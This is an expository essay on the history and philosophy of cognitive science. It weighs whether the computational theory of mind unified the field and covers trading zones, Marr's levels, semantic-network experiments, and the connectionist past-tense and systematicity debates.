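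People can agree on a phenomenon, and on what would count as explaining it, without agreeing on the explanation. Biologists with different theories of how the turtle's shell evolved all accept that a turtle's shoulder blades are inside its ribs. In evolutionary developmental biology, some researchers attribute novelties mainly to changes in networks of genes, some to physical forces in tissues, and others to responses to the environment that later became hereditary. They also disagree about which traits count as novel. Love argues that they can still agree on which questions an explanation must answer, so an account of the turtle's shell that answers them is an achievement whether or not everyone calls the shell a novelty.

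Identifying a bone as a shoulder blade takes some anatomical theory, but all sides accept that theory, and it does not include any view of how the bone got there. The reply therefore works as long as the phenomenon can be described without relying on the theories in dispute, even if the description relies on other theory. Galison's research on physics suggests that such descriptions are often available. He found that experimenters had their own standards for deciding whether an effect was real, and that they saw no unbridgeable gap between their work before and after a theoretical break such as special relativity in 1905.

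The reply fails when stating the problem requires one of the disputed theories. Lenton and his colleagues asked for research on tipping elements in the social and economic system, meaning parts that, like an ice sheet, could change abruptly at a threshold. This assumes that the mathematics of tipping elements applies to an economy. For a social scientist who rejects that assumption, the problem doesn't exist, so she has no rival solution to offer.

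A shared problem also fails to hold a field together when people agree on the phenomenon but not on the criteria for a good explanation. Love says that these criteria partly reflect what researchers value, such as generality, and that they change over time. In the 1980s some biologists worked with physical scientists on how tissues take shape. Later, explanations based on gene networks became dominant, and biologists paid less attention to the physics until interest revived fairly recently. The phenomenon was the same, but biologists had changed their minds about what a good explanation should contain, and so about which disciplines they needed, as Gärtner and Clowes would expect.

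A shared problem requires some shared beliefs, but these can be much more limited than a shared theory of the solution. If both sides of a dispute can state what needs explaining, and what would count as success, in terms that neither rejects, they may be able to keep cooperating even after giving up a shared theory.

### Trading zones

Galison describes a kind of cooperation that may need neither a common theory nor a common problem. In physics, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own journals and conferences, and sometimes disagree about which entities exist. At first he thought this division made physics stronger, because experimenters could carry on while theorists changed their minds. But the more independent he took the three groups to be, the harder it was to explain how they communicated and what held physics together.

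Galison used anthropologists' studies of trade to explain how groups with different beliefs can work together. Two peoples can agree on rules of exchange even if they disagree about what the goods are for. In his example, one person swaps a salt shaker for a statuette, which may be a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other. They only have to agree that the two objects can be exchanged. A *trading zone* is a setting where groups coordinate their actions locally in this way despite large differences in belief. If the contact lasts, they may develop a pidgin, a simplified language for a limited purpose, and eventually a creole, which is rich enough for poetry. Galison thinks that mixed fields such as physical chemistry grew in a similar way.

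One of his examples is a procedure for synchronising distant clocks. Operator A sends a signal to operator B, who returns it at once. If the round trip takes 2T, they assume that each leg takes T. A then sends a signal at noon, and B sets his clock to noon plus T when it arrives. Around 1900, French geographers used this procedure to determine longitude, physicists used it in their theories, and philosophers used it to say what it means for two events to be simultaneous. They did not need a common account of time, and a geographer drawing a map did not have the philosopher's problem. The groups were not entirely separate, however, because the mathematician Henri Poincaré worked in all three areas and carried the procedure between them.

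Trading zones can also form around a common problem. Galison's best-known case is the development of radar in the Second World War, when theoretical physicists had to work with radio engineers. SERC's *Trading zones combining cognitive psychology and disciplinary science* (2016) notes that the two groups were working towards a common goal. The case therefore shows that people can cooperate without a common theory, but it is poor evidence that a common purpose is also unnecessary.

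The philosopher Paul Thagard, in *Being Interdisciplinary*, uses the idea of trading zones to explain the success of cognitive science. For Thagard, a trading zone requires only that people from different fields achieve "at least partial communication". In a summary for a symposium, printed in Schunn's *Interdisciplinarity of Cognitive Science* (1998), he names one between psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers, on computational models of thinking, and another between psychologists and philosophers, on how people think and how they ought to. A psychologist could treat a program as a hypothesis about the mind even if its programmer cared mainly about whether it worked.

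If cognitive science held together this way, we would expect strong links between particular pairs of disciplines and weak links elsewhere, much like the hexagon in the Sloan report. A disagreement about the nature of thought would not necessarily have broken these links, because people can trade without agreeing about what they are trading. The links would be in more danger if researchers in one discipline stopped finding the other's work useful. A programmer could stop reading about psychological experiments because they no longer helped her write better programs, without changing her mind about whether thinking is computation.

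## The computational theory of mind and how far it united cognitive science

Whether the computational theory of mind united cognitive science depends on which version its supporters were claiming. Some versions gave linguists, programmers and psychologists reasons to check one another's results, while others gave them very few.

### Symbols and rules

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to define precisely what it means to follow a step-by-step procedure. The machine has a long tape of squares, each blank or marked with a symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

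Suppose the tape holds 11+111 and the head starts at the left end in state A. Five rules are enough to add the two numbers:

1. In state A, on a 1, move right and stay in state A.
2. In state A, on a +, write a 1 over it, move right and go to state B.
3. In state B, on a 1, move right and stay in state B.
4. In state B, on a blank, move left and go to state C.
5. In state C, on a 1, erase it and stop.

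The machine changes the + in 11+111 to a 1, which makes six strokes in a row, and then erases the last stroke, leaving 11111. This is the correct sum of two and three, although none of the rules refers to numbers. The machine responds only to the shapes of the marks, and its answer is right because the rules happen to fit what the marks stand for. This is what people mean by manipulating symbols by their form alone.

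The idea removed an old obstacle to explaining thought mechanically, which is that the meaning of a thought doesn't seem able to cause anything physical. If thoughts have parts with physical shapes, and the rules for manipulating those shapes fit their meanings, a mechanism can reason without containing anything that understands. Logic already had rules of this kind. For example, one rule allows "it is snowing or it is raining" to be written after "it is raining", and the same step never leads from a true sentence to a false one, whatever the two sentences are. Newell and Simon's 1956 program found its proofs by applying such rules.

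Turing also showed that one machine could imitate any other if someone wrote the other machine's rules on its tape. Abrahamsen and Bechtel trace cognitive scientists' ideas about the mind back to these abstract machines, by way of John von Neumann's design for stored-program computers. A computer's program can be described without describing its circuits, and psychologists hoped to describe thinking in the same way, without waiting for neuroscience.

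Newell and Simon generalized this in 1976 as the *physical symbol system hypothesis*. Such a system is any physical device that stores symbols, builds structures out of them and changes those structures by rules. They proposed that a large enough physical symbol system can be generally intelligent, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be one. The second claim covers people, whom they had already been treating as symbol systems for years. They asked volunteers to think aloud while solving problems, and built some of the strategies they heard, such as reasoning backwards from the goal, into programs made of conditional rules.

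The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that the mind's symbols form a language, though not one that people speak. On this view, a thought is a sentence in the inner language. Someone with symbols for dogs, cats and chasing can combine them to think that the dog is chasing the cat or that the cat is chasing the dog. Fodor's main argument was that the best psychological theories of how people decide, learn concepts and perceive all described computations, and computations need representations to work on. He also concluded, and this was much harder to accept, that nobody ever learns a really new concept. This seems to follow because a child learning a concept has to form a hypothesis about it, and she can only do so in an inner language that can already express the concept.

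### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, offered a way to divide the work. In *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, he distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The *computational level* covers what the system computes and why. (The name is confusing, since this level concerns the task and not the method.) The *algorithmic level* covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The *implementation level* covers how physical parts carry out that procedure.

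The five-rule machine and a schoolchild doing sums both add, so they are alike at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level because the machine uses rows of strokes while the child uses digits and carries the tens. A second machine that followed the same five rules with beads instead of ink would differ from the first only in implementation.

Marr's levels let several disciplines work on one subject. A linguist might specify what speakers compute when they understand a sentence, psychologists and programmers might look for the procedure, and neuroscientists might find out how neurons carry it out. The levels constrain one another, since the procedure has to compute what the top level specifies and the brain has to run it as fast as people do. But the constraint is loose, because many procedures compute the same thing. Researchers can therefore use the levels to coordinate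 their work, or to excuse staying at one level and ignoring research at the others.

### The broad and the classical thesis

Marr's scheme doesn't require the procedure to operate on sentence-like symbols, so it suits the broad computational thesis as well as the classical one.

Someone might find her way home using stored instructions, such as "at the church, turn left", and rules for applying them, as the classical thesis would lead us to expect. She might instead use an inner map on which distances correspond to distances in the town, or a network of neuron-like units whose overall pattern of activity represents where she is. The map and the network fit the broad thesis but not the classical one. If she walked downhill because she lived at the bottom of the valley, and nothing in her head represented home or the route, her behaviour would not fit even the broad thesis.

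Turing's machine, Newell and Simon's hypothesis and Fodor's inner language are all on the classical side. In the 1970s, Kosslyn and the other defenders of mental images accepted the broad thesis but rejected the classical one for at least some kinds of thinking. This was before connectionism revived, so the classical thesis was already in dispute when the field was getting its name.

### One sentence and three disciplines

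The classical thesis is the more specific of the two, and a short sentence shows how it could make disciplines depend on one another. Four rules of grammar are enough for the example. The first two are ones that Abrahamsen and Bechtel use to illustrate Chomsky's approach, and the others are simplifications:

- S → NP VP (a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase)
- VP → V (NP) (a verb phrase is a verb, with or without a noun phrase after it)
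- NP → a name, or "the" and a noun
- S → "while" S S (a sentence can be "while" followed by two sentences)

To parse "Anna dressed the baby", a program labels "Anna" as a noun phrase, "dressed" as a verb and "the baby" as another noun phrase. It then combines the verb and the second noun phrase into a verb phrase, and combines "Anna" with that verb phrase to make a sentence. These combining steps use only the labels, so the program needs no information about what a baby is to carry them out.

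"While Anna dressed the baby spat", without a comma, has only one complete grammatical analysis, in which Anna dressed herself and the baby spat. But a program that works from left to right reaches "the baby" before "spat", and programmers can handle this in different ways. One program might attach "the baby" to "dressed" at once, and then have to undo this because "spat" has no subject. Another might keep both analyses open and drop the one that fails. Both programs use the same grammar and arrive at the same answer.

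A psychologist can help choose between them by timing people as they read. The first program implies a delay at "spat", and the second implies little or none. In 1982 Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner tracked the eyes of people reading sentences with this kind of trap, and found that readers slowed down or looked back where their first analysis failed. This favours the first program, although a program that kept both analyses open but preferred one might show the same delay.

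The psychologist also needs the linguist to design the experiment. "Slept" doesn't take an object, so "While Anna slept the baby spat" should cause less trouble if readers use their knowledge of the verb straight away. If people were just as slow with "slept", the programmer would have to change when the program uses that knowledge. The linguist can also learn from the programmer, because writing a program can expose problems that are easy to miss in a written rule. For example, if a rule allows a sentence to consist of a sentence, "and" and another sentence, a program that looks for a sentence by first looking for a sentence will loop forever without reaching a word. Someone then has to rewrite either the rule or the procedure.

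A linguist can escape much of this pressure, however, by saying that the grammar describes what speakers know and not the steps they go through. Chomsky himself distinguished *competence* from *performance* in this way, and Marr accordingly classed Chomsky's grammar as a theory at the computational level. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that, by 1970, cognitive scientists who favoured Chomsky had concluded that competence was related to performance more abstractly than they first thought, and most others thought they could do without the notion of competence. In 1972 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a much-admired program that followed English commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. He found Chomsky's grammar unsuitable and instead heavily adapted one by another linguist, Michael Halliday. So even before the field had a name, its best-known language program did not use its best-known grammar,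 though both sides still held that thinking is computation.

### Evidence that the theory united the field

In 1978, the Sloan committee stated that a "common research objective" had brought cognitive science into existence (quoted in Gentner, 2019, *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*). The objective was to discover "the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how they are built into the brain.

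The objective assumes that the mind represents things and computes, so a strict behaviourist could not have adopted it, even though it sounds more like a problem than a theory. It does not mention sentence-like symbols, so its authors were committed only to the broad thesis. The wording also suited its reader, the Sloan Foundation, because it offered the link from brain to mind that the foundation wanted.

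In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive science, Thagard makes a similar claim about the whole field. He writes that its "central hypothesis" is that we can best understand thinking in terms of representational structures in the mind and computational procedures that operate on them. He then describes about ten approaches in the same form. According to the logical approach, for instance, people have representations like sentences in logic and procedures for drawing inferences from them, and the procedures produce the conclusions people reach. According to the imagery approach, people have visual images and procedures such as scanning and rotating them, and these produce the behaviour.

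The common form lets people with very different views describe what they disagree about. But it leaves open the kind of representation and the kind of procedure, and almost all of the research consists of specifying them. Thagard himself says that much important work in artificial intelligence has examined ways of representing knowledge in relative isolation from experimental psychology. Researchers can evidently accept the central hypothesis without using one another's results.

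The philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt gives a fuller account in *What Is Cognitive Science?* (1993). She describes a field by its shared research framework, a set of basic questions together with assumptions about the subject matter and how to study it. In cognitive science, she argues, the questions have the form "For the normal, typical adult, what precisely is the human capacity to ___?", with a capacity such as recognising faces in the blank. The main assumption about the subject matter is that the mind or brain is a conventional computer, a connectionist one or some combination of the two. This framework partly resembles Lakatos's hard core, but her version is broad enough to include the connectionists.

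Garfield (1999), in *Just What Is Cognitive Science Anyway?*, objects that this breadth leaves her with two bad options. If "computer" has a definite meaning, much of the neuroscience within the field does not assume that the brain is one. If anything can count as a computer, the assumption is trivial and would apply equally well to any science that uses mathematics. He also thinks her questions leave out much of what cognitive scientists study, including children, animals and people with brain damage.

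The charge of triviality can be answered. A physiologist can describe a stomach with equations, but nothing in a stomach stands for anything else, so digestion is not computation in the broad sense. Behaviourists denied that psychology needed inner representations, which they could hardly have done if the broad thesis were empty. Garfield's other option is harder to avoid. Some cognitive scientists study perception and the control of movement without using representations, so the thesis was never quite universal in the field.

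Von Eckardt also asked what it would take for such a field to meet its ideal of being multidisciplinary. On a *localist* conception, each piece of research should combine disciplines. On a *holist* conception, which she prefers, several disciplines should contribute to the field's common research programme, even if each study stays within one of them. A single paper that contained the grammar, the program and the reading experiment on "While Anna dressed the baby spat" would meet the localist standard, but three separate papers would be enough for the holist one, provided that they addressed parts of the same question.

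Von Eckardt was responding to *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (Schunn, Crowley and Okada, 1998), which estimated that about 30 to 50 per cent of the society's recent work was multidisciplinary. A localist would treat that share as a measure of the field's success, but a holist would not consider it decisive, since even a field of specialists could be doing well. The holist view makes premise 1 more plausible, because a shared framework could hold the field together without everyone writing joint papers. But papers on the same question produce cohesion only if somebody uses them together. Von Eckardt's framework explains how their results could fit together, but further evidence is needed to show that anyone combined them.

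Some of the best evidence concerns how people store facts. In the 1960s M. Ross Quillian, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, designed programs that represented knowledge as a *semantic network*, in which links connect concepts. Suppose "canary" has a link to "bird" and "bird" has a link to "animal". The program can save space by storing "is yellow" with canary, "has wings" with bird and "has skin" with animal, then following the links to find what else is true of canaries. If people store facts this way, they should take longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that it is yellow. Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins tested this in 1969 and found the predicted order. Later experiments showed that the number of links doesn't fully explain response times, since people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a chicken is, although both are one link from "bird".

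Here a technique for saving computer memory became a hypothesis about people, and a result about people gave programmers and psychologists a reason to revise it. Psychologists at Stanford and UCSD went on to build large models of memory on semantic networks. The computational theory contributed to this research, because the experiment would have been pointless to anyone who thought that the way a program stores facts is unrelated to the way a person does. But the research also depended on a definite claim about which symbols people store and how they search them, since the general idea that cognition is information processing would not have given anyone a reason to time answers about canaries.

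### The founders' testimony

Núñez and colleagues had claimed that the founders meant cognitive science to have integrated theories. Gentner disagreed, so in August 2019 she sent their article to two of the founders and asked whether this was true. Donald Norman, who helped start the society, the journal and the department at UCSD, replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. He said that no discipline has one, including physics and biology. He added that cognitive science has to cover both the neurological basis of cognition and the role of metaphor in thought, and he could not imagine one theoretical perspective uniting them.

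Collins, who co-authored the canary experiment, said he had not thought about the question at the time and doubted that Norman or their fellow founder Roger Schank had. They simply thought that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were "addressing related issues", and that it would be good to have a journal on their theoretical interactions.

Records from the 1970s support both men's accounts. This support matters because they were recalling their intentions after forty years, and were answering a question that came with an article calling their field a failure. The journal's first subtitle named artificial intelligence, psychology and language, the same three areas as in Collins's letter. Norman was also one of the hosts of the 1979 conference that revived neural networks, and he and David Rumelhart wrote the introduction to the resulting book. He would have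 been unlikely to do this if he had believed that the field depended on everyone accepting symbols and rules.

The letters are strong evidence against the claim that the founders wanted a single theory of cognition. They are much weaker evidence against premise 1, because someone can expect many theories of cognition and still assume that all of them will describe computations over representations. Gentner herself says the field keeps a core commitment to representation and processing, though it has become more flexible about what these are. Unlike Núñez and colleagues, she thinks this commitment should not have grown into something more specific.

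She compares cognitive scientists to people who speak different languages and have gathered to solve a common problem. The six languages are unlikely to merge into one, but each person tries to learn one or two of the others, and the most productive conversations are between two disciplines, or at most three. Even a disagreement can help, because people may discover that a neighbouring field's assumptions contradict their own.

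Gentner's picture describes the canary experiment well and fits the pairwise links of the Sloan hexagon, but it is less clear what problem the whole group shares. "How does the mind work?" is a shared topic rather than a shared problem, and only some of the researchers share a specific problem such as "Why do readers slow down at 'spat'?" The picture therefore explains local cooperation well, but not why these particular researchers came together or why they stayed.

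### Other things that may have united the field

Opposition to behaviourism may have united cognitive science. Miller calls the cognitive revolution in psychology a counter-revolution against behaviourism. He recalls Chomsky remarking that defining psychology as the science of behaviour was like defining physics as the science of meter reading. Psychologists who had to translate their ideas into behaviourist terms to seem respectable had good reason to welcome a linguist who publicly attacked behaviourism.

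But behaviourism was mainly a problem for experimental psychologists in the United States. According to Miller, it didn't affect Frederic Bartlett's research on memory in Cambridge, and Jean Piaget was studying children's minds in Geneva with a large following. Computer scientists had never had to free themselves from it. By 1970 cognitive psychology had a well-known textbook and its own journal, so the psychologists had largely won before anyone founded the Cognitive Science Society. Opposition to behaviourism probably explains why some psychologists and linguists became allies around 1960, but it doesn't explain why several disciplines set up institutions together in the late 1970s.

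Money is a better explanation of the institutions. Miller says that it hardly mattered what anyone called the new work until the Sloan Foundation took an interest in 1976. Harvard had been calling it cognitive studies, and Carnegie Mellon information-processing psychology. One of Sloan's smaller grants helped Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell's medical school, start what became cognitive neuroscience. That grant supported a link that computer models had done little to create. In a later chapter, *Interdisciplinarity Now and Then*, Schunn, Crowley and Okada suggest that other funders may have brought disciplines together by paying for applied research, particularly on education and training, since practical problems seldom fit within one discipline. They add that productive research also attracts money. The links on the Sloan hexagon existed before the foundation's programme began, so the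 grants cannot have created the cooperation from nothing.

The computer may also have united people by serving as a shared tool. In 1957 the Social Science Research Council, an American body that supports research, set up a committee on the use of computers to simulate human thinking, with money from the Ford Foundation. The Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* describes the summer institute that followed in 1958 at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica. The committee wanted more social scientists to try what its report calls "a novel set of techniques, of unknown potential". They could do so without accepting any theory of what thought is, just as meteorologists can simulate storms on computers without believing that a storm is a computation.

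The tool also brought a standard. Schunn and his co-authors say that the Cognitive Science Society tended to favour models that run over models that exist only on paper. A psychologist and a programmer can both check whether a model runs and whether its output matches the data, so they can judge each other's work without sharing a discipline. The standard suited others less well, including linguists who were describing competence, and philosophers. Authors in *Cognitive Science* cited linguistics quite often, at about 12 per cent of the references that Schunn and his co-authors classified, but linguists rarely wrote for the journal. Chomsky's school had supplied one of the best examples of mental computation, but in the three years sampled between 1980 and 1994, no main article in its leading journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*, cited *Cognitive Science*.

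In Newell and Simon's work, the computer as a tool is difficult to separate from the theory that thinking is computation. They compared a program's steps with what people said while solving the same problem, because they treated the program as a claim about what goes on in a person's head. They would have had little reason to make that comparison if they had used the computer only as a calculator. At least this pair of disciplines needed both the tool and the theory.

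### Which thesis the founders shared

The speakers Miller heard at MIT in 1956 pictured the mind in different ways. Newell, Simon and Chomsky described rules operating on symbols, but Rochester's group had simulated a network of brain cells. Others presented signal-detection theory, which uses statistics to explain how people pick out faint signals from noise. All of them could agree that something inside a person processes information. Few could have been defending the classical thesis as a doctrine, since Newell and Simon did not state their physical symbol system hypothesis until twenty years later.

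They also had little reason to separate the two theses. In LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?*, Dawson adds that researchers assumed the brain was digital, like the computers that gave them their idea of information processing. A nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and they likened this to a statement being true or false. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such simplified cells could compute any logical function. As long as brains, computers and logic seemed to work the same way, someone could hold the broad thesis and assume the classical one came with it.

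In *The future of cognitive science is pluralistic, but what does that mean?*, Osbeck and de Freitas Araujo describe the early field as having a narrow set of assumptions about its subject matter, while Gentner describes it as open from the start. Osbeck and de Freitas Araujo are right about the researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology who wrote most of the journal's early articles, and who mostly built models out of symbols and rules. Gentner is right about the six disciplines on the hexagon as a whole, which only ever shared the broad computational thesis, with some exceptions.

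The classical thesis united people, as the canary experiment shows, but only a small group, and it gave them a reason to put off studying the brain. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that cognitive scientists of the late 1970s followed neuroscience but made no major attempt to connect their work to it, even though the Sloan committee had included the brain in its statement of the field's objective.

The broad thesis could include everyone, so it could do much less. It shares this weakness with "feedback" in cybernetics, but unlike feedback, it sets a standard for explanations. An adequate explanation has to specify what people represent and what they do with those representations, so a list of which stimuli produce which responses is not enough. In Love's terms, this standard is a criterion of adequacy, and it explains why a psychologist might find a grammar or a program worth reading.

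Premise 1 is therefore about half right. A fairly specific version of the theory, along with money and a common tool, helped unite artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. The belief shared with the other disciplines was too weak to unite them on its own, and they were not very united in any case. A challenge to symbols and rules would mainly threaten the close partnership between psychologists and programmers. The broader standard would remain as long as the challengers still explained behaviour by what people represent and how they process it.

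## The connectionist challenge to symbols and rules

The connectionists kept that broader standard but thought they could meet it without symbols and rules. Some had belonged to the partnership that symbols helped create. David Rumelhart, for example, had worked with Donald Norman on semantic-network models of memory in the early 1970s. In 1986 he and the psychologist James McClelland, with colleagues, published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and networks of neuron-like units became a serious rival to symbolic programs.

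### How a connectionist network works

A connectionist network consists of *units* and the connections between them. In the simplest networks, a unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each connection has a *weight*, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another towards being on or off. To work out a unit's state, the computer multiplies the state of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. The unit turns on if the total is above its threshold.

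Suppose three input units feed one output unit through weights of 1, 2 and −3, and the threshold is 0. If the first and third inputs are on and the second is off, the total is (1 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (1 × −3) = −2, so the output unit stays off. Now suppose it should have been on. A simple learning rule adds 1 to the weight from every active input and subtracts 1 from the threshold. The weights become 2, 2 and −2, and the threshold becomes −1. The second weight stays the same because its input was off. The same input now gives 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, which is above −1, so the output unit turns on. If the unit had been on when it should have been off, the rule would have made the opposite changes, and if the output had been correct, it would have changed nothing.

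This is learning by *error correction*. With many examples and thousands of weights, the same small adjustments can produce a network that gives the right output for every example, if some set of weights can do so.

In the five-rule adding machine, one can point to the rule that replaces the plus sign, but one cannot point to a rule in a trained network, because all the weights contribute to every answer. Rumelhart and McClelland borrow a comparison with a honeycomb from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A simple rule describes the pattern of the cells, but the wax does not contain that rule, and the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

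Simple networks also lack symbols with parts. The written sentence "the dog is chasing the cat" contains the word "dog", but a unit that stands for the whole event contains no smaller unit that stands for the dog. These networks still compute over representations in the broad sense, because their units stand for things and their weights determine how a pattern that represents one thing produces a pattern that represents another.

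### The past-tense model

Children learning English often say "went" and "came" correctly at first, then start saying "goed" and "comed", and only later return to the correct forms. They can also add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko found that children who had learned an invented verb, "rick", tended to say "ricked". Psychologists took this as strong evidence that children learn a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), tried to reproduce the sequence with a network that contained no rule.

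Their network received the sounds of a verb and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Because a set of units that are on or off has no order, the model captured the order of sounds by representing each one together with its neighbours. "Came" became three overlapping triples: the start of the word with *k* and the vowel, then *k*, the vowel and *m*, then the vowel, *m* and the end of the word. English has too many possible triples to give each its own unit, so the units stood for combinations of broader features. One unit came on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as *k* and *m* both do. Each of the 460 input units was connected to each of the 460 output units, giving 211,600 weights, all of which started at zero.

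The output units were also slightly random. The probability that a unit turned on was

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T)),

where T sets the amount of randomness. If the total exceeds the threshold by 45 and T is 15, the probability is about 0.95. The randomness let the network give different answers on different occasions, as children do, and slowed its learning.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes, they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for 190 more passes. They held out 86 rarer verbs for testing.

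The network did well on the first ten verbs. When the other 410 were added, it did just as well on the regular verbs among the ten but worse on the irregular ones. For about twenty passes, its output matched forms like "gived" better than "gave". It then recovered the correct forms, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

A toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why this happens. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 patterns, only 1-4-7 is an exception and stays as it is. Rumelhart and McClelland first taught the network the exception and a single regular pattern, and it got close to 90 per cent of the output units right. When they introduced all 18 patterns, 17 out of every 18 lessons involved swapping, and the network started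 to swap the exception too. After 500 passes, its weights worked for nearly everything. The child who says "goed" might likewise be responding to a large influx of regular verbs, without having formulated a rule.

On the 86 verbs it had not been trained on, the network produced over 90 per cent of the sound features correctly. It did less well at assembling whole words. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was the only one strong enough to count as an answer. For 12 others it competed with a wrong form, for six only wrong forms were strong enough, and for the last six no form was. Some answers to irregular verbs were impressive, such as "wept" and "clung", but other answers were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed".

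Many of the network's mistakes during training resembled children's. The linguists Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found that preschoolers often leave verbs unchanged if they already end in *t* or *d*, as adults do with "hit", and the network came to do the same. Stan Kuczaj had found that forms like "wented" become more common relative to forms like "goed" as children get older, and the network's errors shifted in roughly the same direction. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out the rules, "nor even that there are rules".

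### Pinker and Prince's criticism

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince answered at length in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They call the model a "tour de force" and praise it for making predictions precise enough to check, but they argue that it is wrong about both the language and how children learn it.

Part of the trouble is that the network converts the sound of a verb directly into the sound of its past tense. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only the sound must give both verbs the same past tense. Linguists avoid the problem by giving each word its own entry, in which the sound is only one item, and by separating the rules for building words from the rules for pronouncing them. Speakers also rely on more than sound, as when baseball commentators say that a batter "flied out" because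 this verb comes from the noun "fly ball" and so takes the regular ending.

Coding words into triples also causes problems. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain exactly the same triples, so the network cannot distinguish them. It could also easily learn to form the past tense by reversing the word, which no human language does. A theory of language learning should explain why some rules are common and others never occur.

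Their objection to the account of children's errors is more serious, because that account was the model's main achievement. The model's performance dropped when the training set changed from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted exaggerating how sudden this change was, but thought it realistic on a scale of years, since young children's vocabularies grow explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince examined transcripts of children's speech and did not find the necessary surge in the proportion of regular verbs when the errors began. If they are right, the model made the same errors as children for a different reason.

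Rumelhart and McClelland had a fair reply to the complaint that their network often failed on new verbs, since the children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. But children who fail such a test rarely say anything like the network's "membled".

Not all of these criticisms apply to networks in general. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network, which processes sounds in order, overcame many of the old model's faults. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues tested the same kind of network on invented verbs. They found that its answers varied between training runs and matched people's judgements less well than those of an older rule-based model. In a letter of the late 1980s, Pinker and Prince had already separated the question of whether networks could learn the past tense from their own question of how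 people learn it. They denied ever claiming that networks could not learn it in principle.

Pinker later proposed that people use two mechanisms: a rule for regular verbs and an associative memory for irregular ones, in which similar words influence each other much as they do in a network. The two sides could now derive opposite predictions, which McClelland and Patterson describe in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. Pinker's theory implies that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that they apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and that brain damage can disrupt the rule separately from the memory. The connectionist account implies that learning is gradual and sensitive to sound and meaning, and that there is no separate rule to damage. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) think it is unclear which side won.

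### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argue that classicists and connectionists both believe in mental representations but disagree about whether those representations have parts that the mind's processes can use. They thought the existence of rules was the wrong issue, because a classical machine needs explicit symbols but can do without explicit rules. An engineer can wire a procedure into the hardware instead of storing it as a list of instructions. Even a connectionist model that fully succeeded with the past tense would therefore not have refuted the classical thesis as they understood it.

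Their best-known argument that they do has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Thought is *systematic*.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind must explain it.
3. Symbols with parts explain it.
4. A network without such symbols does not.
5. A network with such symbols, and with processes that respond to their structure, merely implements a classical system.

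They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level that psychology studies.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first step by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the corresponding thought, thoughts have no such gaps either. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. It would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

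On the classical view, the two thoughts about John and Mary consist of the same symbols arranged differently, so a mind that can build one already has what it needs to build the other.

A network could instead have one unit for "John loves Mary" and no unit for "Mary loves John". The label on the first unit has parts, but the unit does not, and the network would run the same way if someone changed the label. Separate units for "John as lover" and "Mary as loved" would not help, because within the network "John as lover" is no more closely related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle". Someone could build a network that handled both thoughts, but nothing about networks as such would explain why minds that can think one can always think the other.

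The last step depends on the distinction between a program and its hardware. A desktop computer is also a network of switches that pass signals to each other, yet its program manipulates symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to networks as a theory of how the brain runs the mind's program, but they think psychologists would learn about as much from such a theory as they do from biochemistry. In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin restates the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or implement a language of thought, so either way they offer no alternative to it.

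The third step is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued that symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a grammar in which "John" may come only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. Its symbols would have parts, but it could not produce "Mary loves John." To explain systematicity, a classicist must also assume that the mind's grammar treats all names alike, and a connectionist could make a similar assumption about how networks develop.

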